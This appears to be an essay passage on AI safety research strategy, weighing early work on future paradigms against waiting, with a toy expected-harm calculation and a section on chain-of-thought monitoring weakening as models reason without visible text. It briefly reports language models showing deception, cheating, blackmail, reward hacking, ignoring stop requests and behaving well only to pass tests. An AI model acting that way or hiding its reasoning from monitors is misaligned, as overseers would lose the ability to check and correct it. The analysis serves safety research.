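*Whose Safety?* (2026), a newer count of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, is also relevant to the fourth premise. Of these papers, 72% belong to three areas: interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) and alignment training. Over those years, the emphasis moved from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. However, all the papers came from machine learning, language processing and ethics venues, so the count would have missed work published at, say, a planning conference. It is therefore better evidence that safety researchers follow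 trends within deep learning than that they ignore work outside it.

The four premises justify starting safety research early only if research done before a paradigm arrives is useful once it does.

### Preparing for an unknown technology

Around 2018, safety researchers compared this problem to one in city transport. In the 1890s New York had over a hundred thousand horses, and their dung was a serious threat to public health. Engineers could have spent whole careers finding better ways to remove it, only for cars to replace the horses. Cars had their own dangers, such as exhaust fumes, which nobody in the horse era was working on. Today's safety research might similarly depend on features of current AI, such as training a system first and putting it to use afterwards.

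But some horse-era research would have carried over to cars. Carriages collide too, so an inventor who gave them better brakes or seat belts would also have helped car passengers. A planner could even have imagined extremely fast horses and proposed roads without pedestrians. They might also have worried about what high speed does to the human body, which turned out not to matter. Some wasted effort seems acceptable if it lets researchers start early on the problems that do arise.

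At the time, safety researchers who reviewed the assumptions behind their own machine learning work were fairly relaxed about whether those assumptions would last. They relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in a broad sense that includes evolution strategies, but would have been very surprised if general AI worked in any other way. They thought research on choosing good objectives didn't depend on how a network is built or trained. They relied on only one assumption that they didn't expect to last, that an agent picks from a set of separate actions, and they thought this might be easy to work around. These were quick, intuitive ratings, and people may be inclined to think their own work will last.

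### The case for waiting

Commenting on the ECAI paper in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah doubts that safety research should be more diverse. He suggests that if the dominant paradigm has 50% of AI research, it may well have 80% of future real-world deployments, so it could make sense to give it 80% of safety research. He also thinks it is very difficult to predict which paradigm will become dominant, so it may be more efficient to wait until one does and then redirect resources, even if that takes five years.

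Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could accept the first part of this and still ask for more variety. Suppose each doubling of research on a paradigm is equally useful, and the dominant paradigm accounts for 80% of the expected harm. If that paradigm gets a share x of safety research, the total benefit is proportional to 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln(1 − x), plus a constant. This is largest when 0.8/x = 0.2/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8 and leaves one fifth of safety research for other paradigms. That may or may not be more than they get now, depending on how one counts, but it gives little reason to neglect them. Deployment is also an imperfect guide to harm, since a few systems that run power grids may cause more harm than millions that recommend films.

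Shah's second point is harder to answer, and he has since helped to develop it into a research strategy. He is the first author of Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, which assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way to build more capable AI for the foreseeable future. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, support this assumption with six claims:

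- Growth in computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms has driven AI progress so far.
- This growth can plausibly continue at its historical rate for about five years.
- It will probably continue to make AI more capable.
- The current paradigm has a large head start in expertise and investment. Developers have increased the computing power of the largest training runs about fourfold a year.
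- While it keeps delivering progress, there is less incentive to invest in alternatives.
- No mature alternative shows anything like the same promise.

They mention, as a counterargument to the fifth claim, that the reward for finding a cheaper way to build the largest systems grows as those systems become more expensive.

They also argue for leaving some risks until later, because safety measures are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise, and early ones may turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary. They reject simply waiting for accidents when the harm could be severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, but they would still defer work on risks from capabilities that are not yet foreseeable. This relies on another assumption, that capabilities won't jump suddenly without a comparable jump in computing power and research effort.

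Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could reply that Shah and colleagues' definition of a paradigm is much broader than their own. It includes any approach that scales up computation and data and uses learning and search, so it covers both a game-playing agent and a chatbot. Shah and colleagues' examples of real alternatives are computer emulations of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. Shah and colleagues' assumption could therefore hold even if the particular methods that safety researchers rely on become obsolete.

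Shah and colleagues also use a short time horizon, arguing mainly about the years to 2030, although they expect the current paradigm to last longer. If safety research needs five years to catch up, work on a paradigm that takes over in 2031 should start in 2026. They acknowledge that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate if another paradigm takes over, whereas their approach fails "relatively gracefully" if progress stalls, because the dangerous systems don't arrive.

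### When waiting wins

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. All of these values are invented:

- The chance that a new paradigm replaces the current one is p = 20%.
- The chance that researchers who start early have picked the right paradigm is q = 25%.
- The new paradigm needs D = 5 years of safety research, counted from the time when it has clearly won.
- Early work on the right paradigm reduces this by s = 2 years.
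- Each year in which dangerous systems lack adequate safeguards causes h = 100 units of harm.
- Early work costs 5 units, the harm that the same researchers could have prevented by working on current systems.

The last quantity is the lead time L, the number of years between when the new paradigm becomes dominant and when its first dangerous systems appear. If L is at least D, researchers who wait still finish in time. If L is less than D, waiting leaves D − L unprotected years, and early work can remove up to s of those years. In that case, the expected harm that early work avoids is p × q × h × min(s, D − L).

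| Lead time L | Unprotected years after waiting | Unprotected years after early work on the right paradigm | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit of early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 years | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 years | 3 | 1 | 10 | +5 |

With these values, waiting is better only if the lead time is more than four years. But the quality of the guess matters just as much. If early researchers have only a 10% chance of picking the right paradigm, they avoid at most 4 units of harm, so waiting is better whatever the lead time. Shah has this case in mind when he calls prediction very difficult.

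The result changes again for research that would help under any paradigm, because then q is 100%. Even if such work saves only half a year, it avoids 10 units of harm whenever the lead time is four and a half years or less. Work on general problems, such as how to specify what a system should do, therefore does better in this calculation than work on a particular successor.

The delay that Shah reports covers only the time safety researchers took to turn to a paradigm. They still had to solve its problems after that, so D could be considerably longer than five years. It could also be shorter now that the field is larger and AI does some of the work. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates. If both go twice as fast, D and L both halve, and waiting fails in the same cases as before, although the unprotected period is half as long. But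 part of D is the time people need to notice a change and retrain, or to find funding, and AI may not shorten that as much.

Some early work also doesn't depend on guessing what other people will build. Researchers can try to develop a paradigm because it would be safer, as supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives the main reason for doing so. It is hard to infer from a limited number of tests that a system will behave safely in the many situations it may later encounter, and harder still if the system could behave well just to pass the tests. A method that gave theoretical grounds for expecting safety would avoid much of this difficulty. But it would have to compete with a paradigm that has most of the money and trained staff, so the fourth of Shah and colleagues' claims is a serious obstacle.

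### From reinforcement learning agents to language models

The ECAI paper appeared just before the field's attention moved from agents trained in games and simulations to language models, so the years since 2020 offer a limited test. The shift was smaller than a true change of technique, because language models are neural networks and developers still use reinforcement learning to train them. The biggest change was that a language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining.

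Pretraining eased one large worry, that AI might never understand human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, debated in 2019 whether it ever could. The question was natural for a system like AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the board game Go, learned from millions of games against itself. Pretraining gave language models a fair grasp of what people value without a special method for teaching it. Someone who had spent the 2010s on ways for a game-playing agent to work out human values from nothing would have found that some of that work was no longer needed.

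However, a system can understand values without acting on them, and that problem carried over to language models. Researchers who set out to provoke bad behaviour in these models have found deception, cheating and blackmail. Two of the problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 also remain central: reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how to supervise a system when people can't check everything it does. Shah and colleagues make a version of the second problem the core of their plan. They call it "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge what AI systems do.

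Specific remedies did less well. The repair to Sarsa, for example, has no obvious use in a language model that ignores a request to stop. But language models also made a new remedy possible. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) call this a unique but imperfect opportunity. This remedy would have been hard to develop in 2015 for agents that produced only moves in a game.

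On the whole, this episode supports Shah. Safety researchers turned to language models as those models became dominant, and starting much earlier would have required an unusually good guess. They also had time to learn from mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". In terms of the calculation, the lead time was long enough. But Leike also said that alignment was still "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. If the paradigm changed when systems were already very capable, researchers would have much less time, because the first systems built in the new paradigm could be dangerous.

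### Is the paradigm changing again?

By Shah and colleagues' broad definition, the paradigm of 2025 was still in place at the end of 2026, but some of the features that safety methods depend on were changing. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined this in *Loss of Oversight* for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), partly by interviewing 25 experts. According to Taylor's summary, people can currently oversee AI systems because of properties those systems happen to have. For instance, models reason in readable text, and also use text to store memories and communicate with other systems. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers that nobody can read, or keep changing their weights between uses. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning, which happens inside the network without being written down, will become dominant.

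In December, AISI reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model tested before it managed only problems of about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes readable reasoning as one of several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor and are now weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties weakened faster than they had anticipated.

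Ordinary progress is part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, measured by how well a model predicts text, to better unwritten reasoning. Some changes to network design also improve unwritten reasoning, and one may already be in use. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes the next word.

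None of this would count as a new paradigm in the ECAI paper's categories, because the technique is still neural networks and the artefacts are still agents and dialoguers. Yet it threatens a leading safety method, and researchers counting papers by technique would miss the problem. They would be more likely to catch it by listing safety-relevant features, as the 2019 survey did.

People also foresaw this change. Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025, 17 months before AISI's December results, that the opportunity might be fragile. Researchers who took the warning seriously had a good idea of what to prepare for, so q was high, and the models were already capable, so the lead time was short. Under those conditions, starting work early is better than waiting. AISI's researchers say that the methods that could replace readable reasoning, such as examining a model's internal representations,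 are not yet mature enough to do so.

This is a case for spreading research across the likely next versions of the dominant paradigm. It gives little support to moving researchers to swarms or hand-written planners, because nobody has comparable evidence that a shift to either is approaching. It strongly supports the modest request, though. Taylor and his colleagues at AISI recommend that developers state which properties of a system their safety claims rely on, so that those claims don't "silently expire" when the system changes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made much the same request in 2020, but about techniques and artefacts rather than properties.
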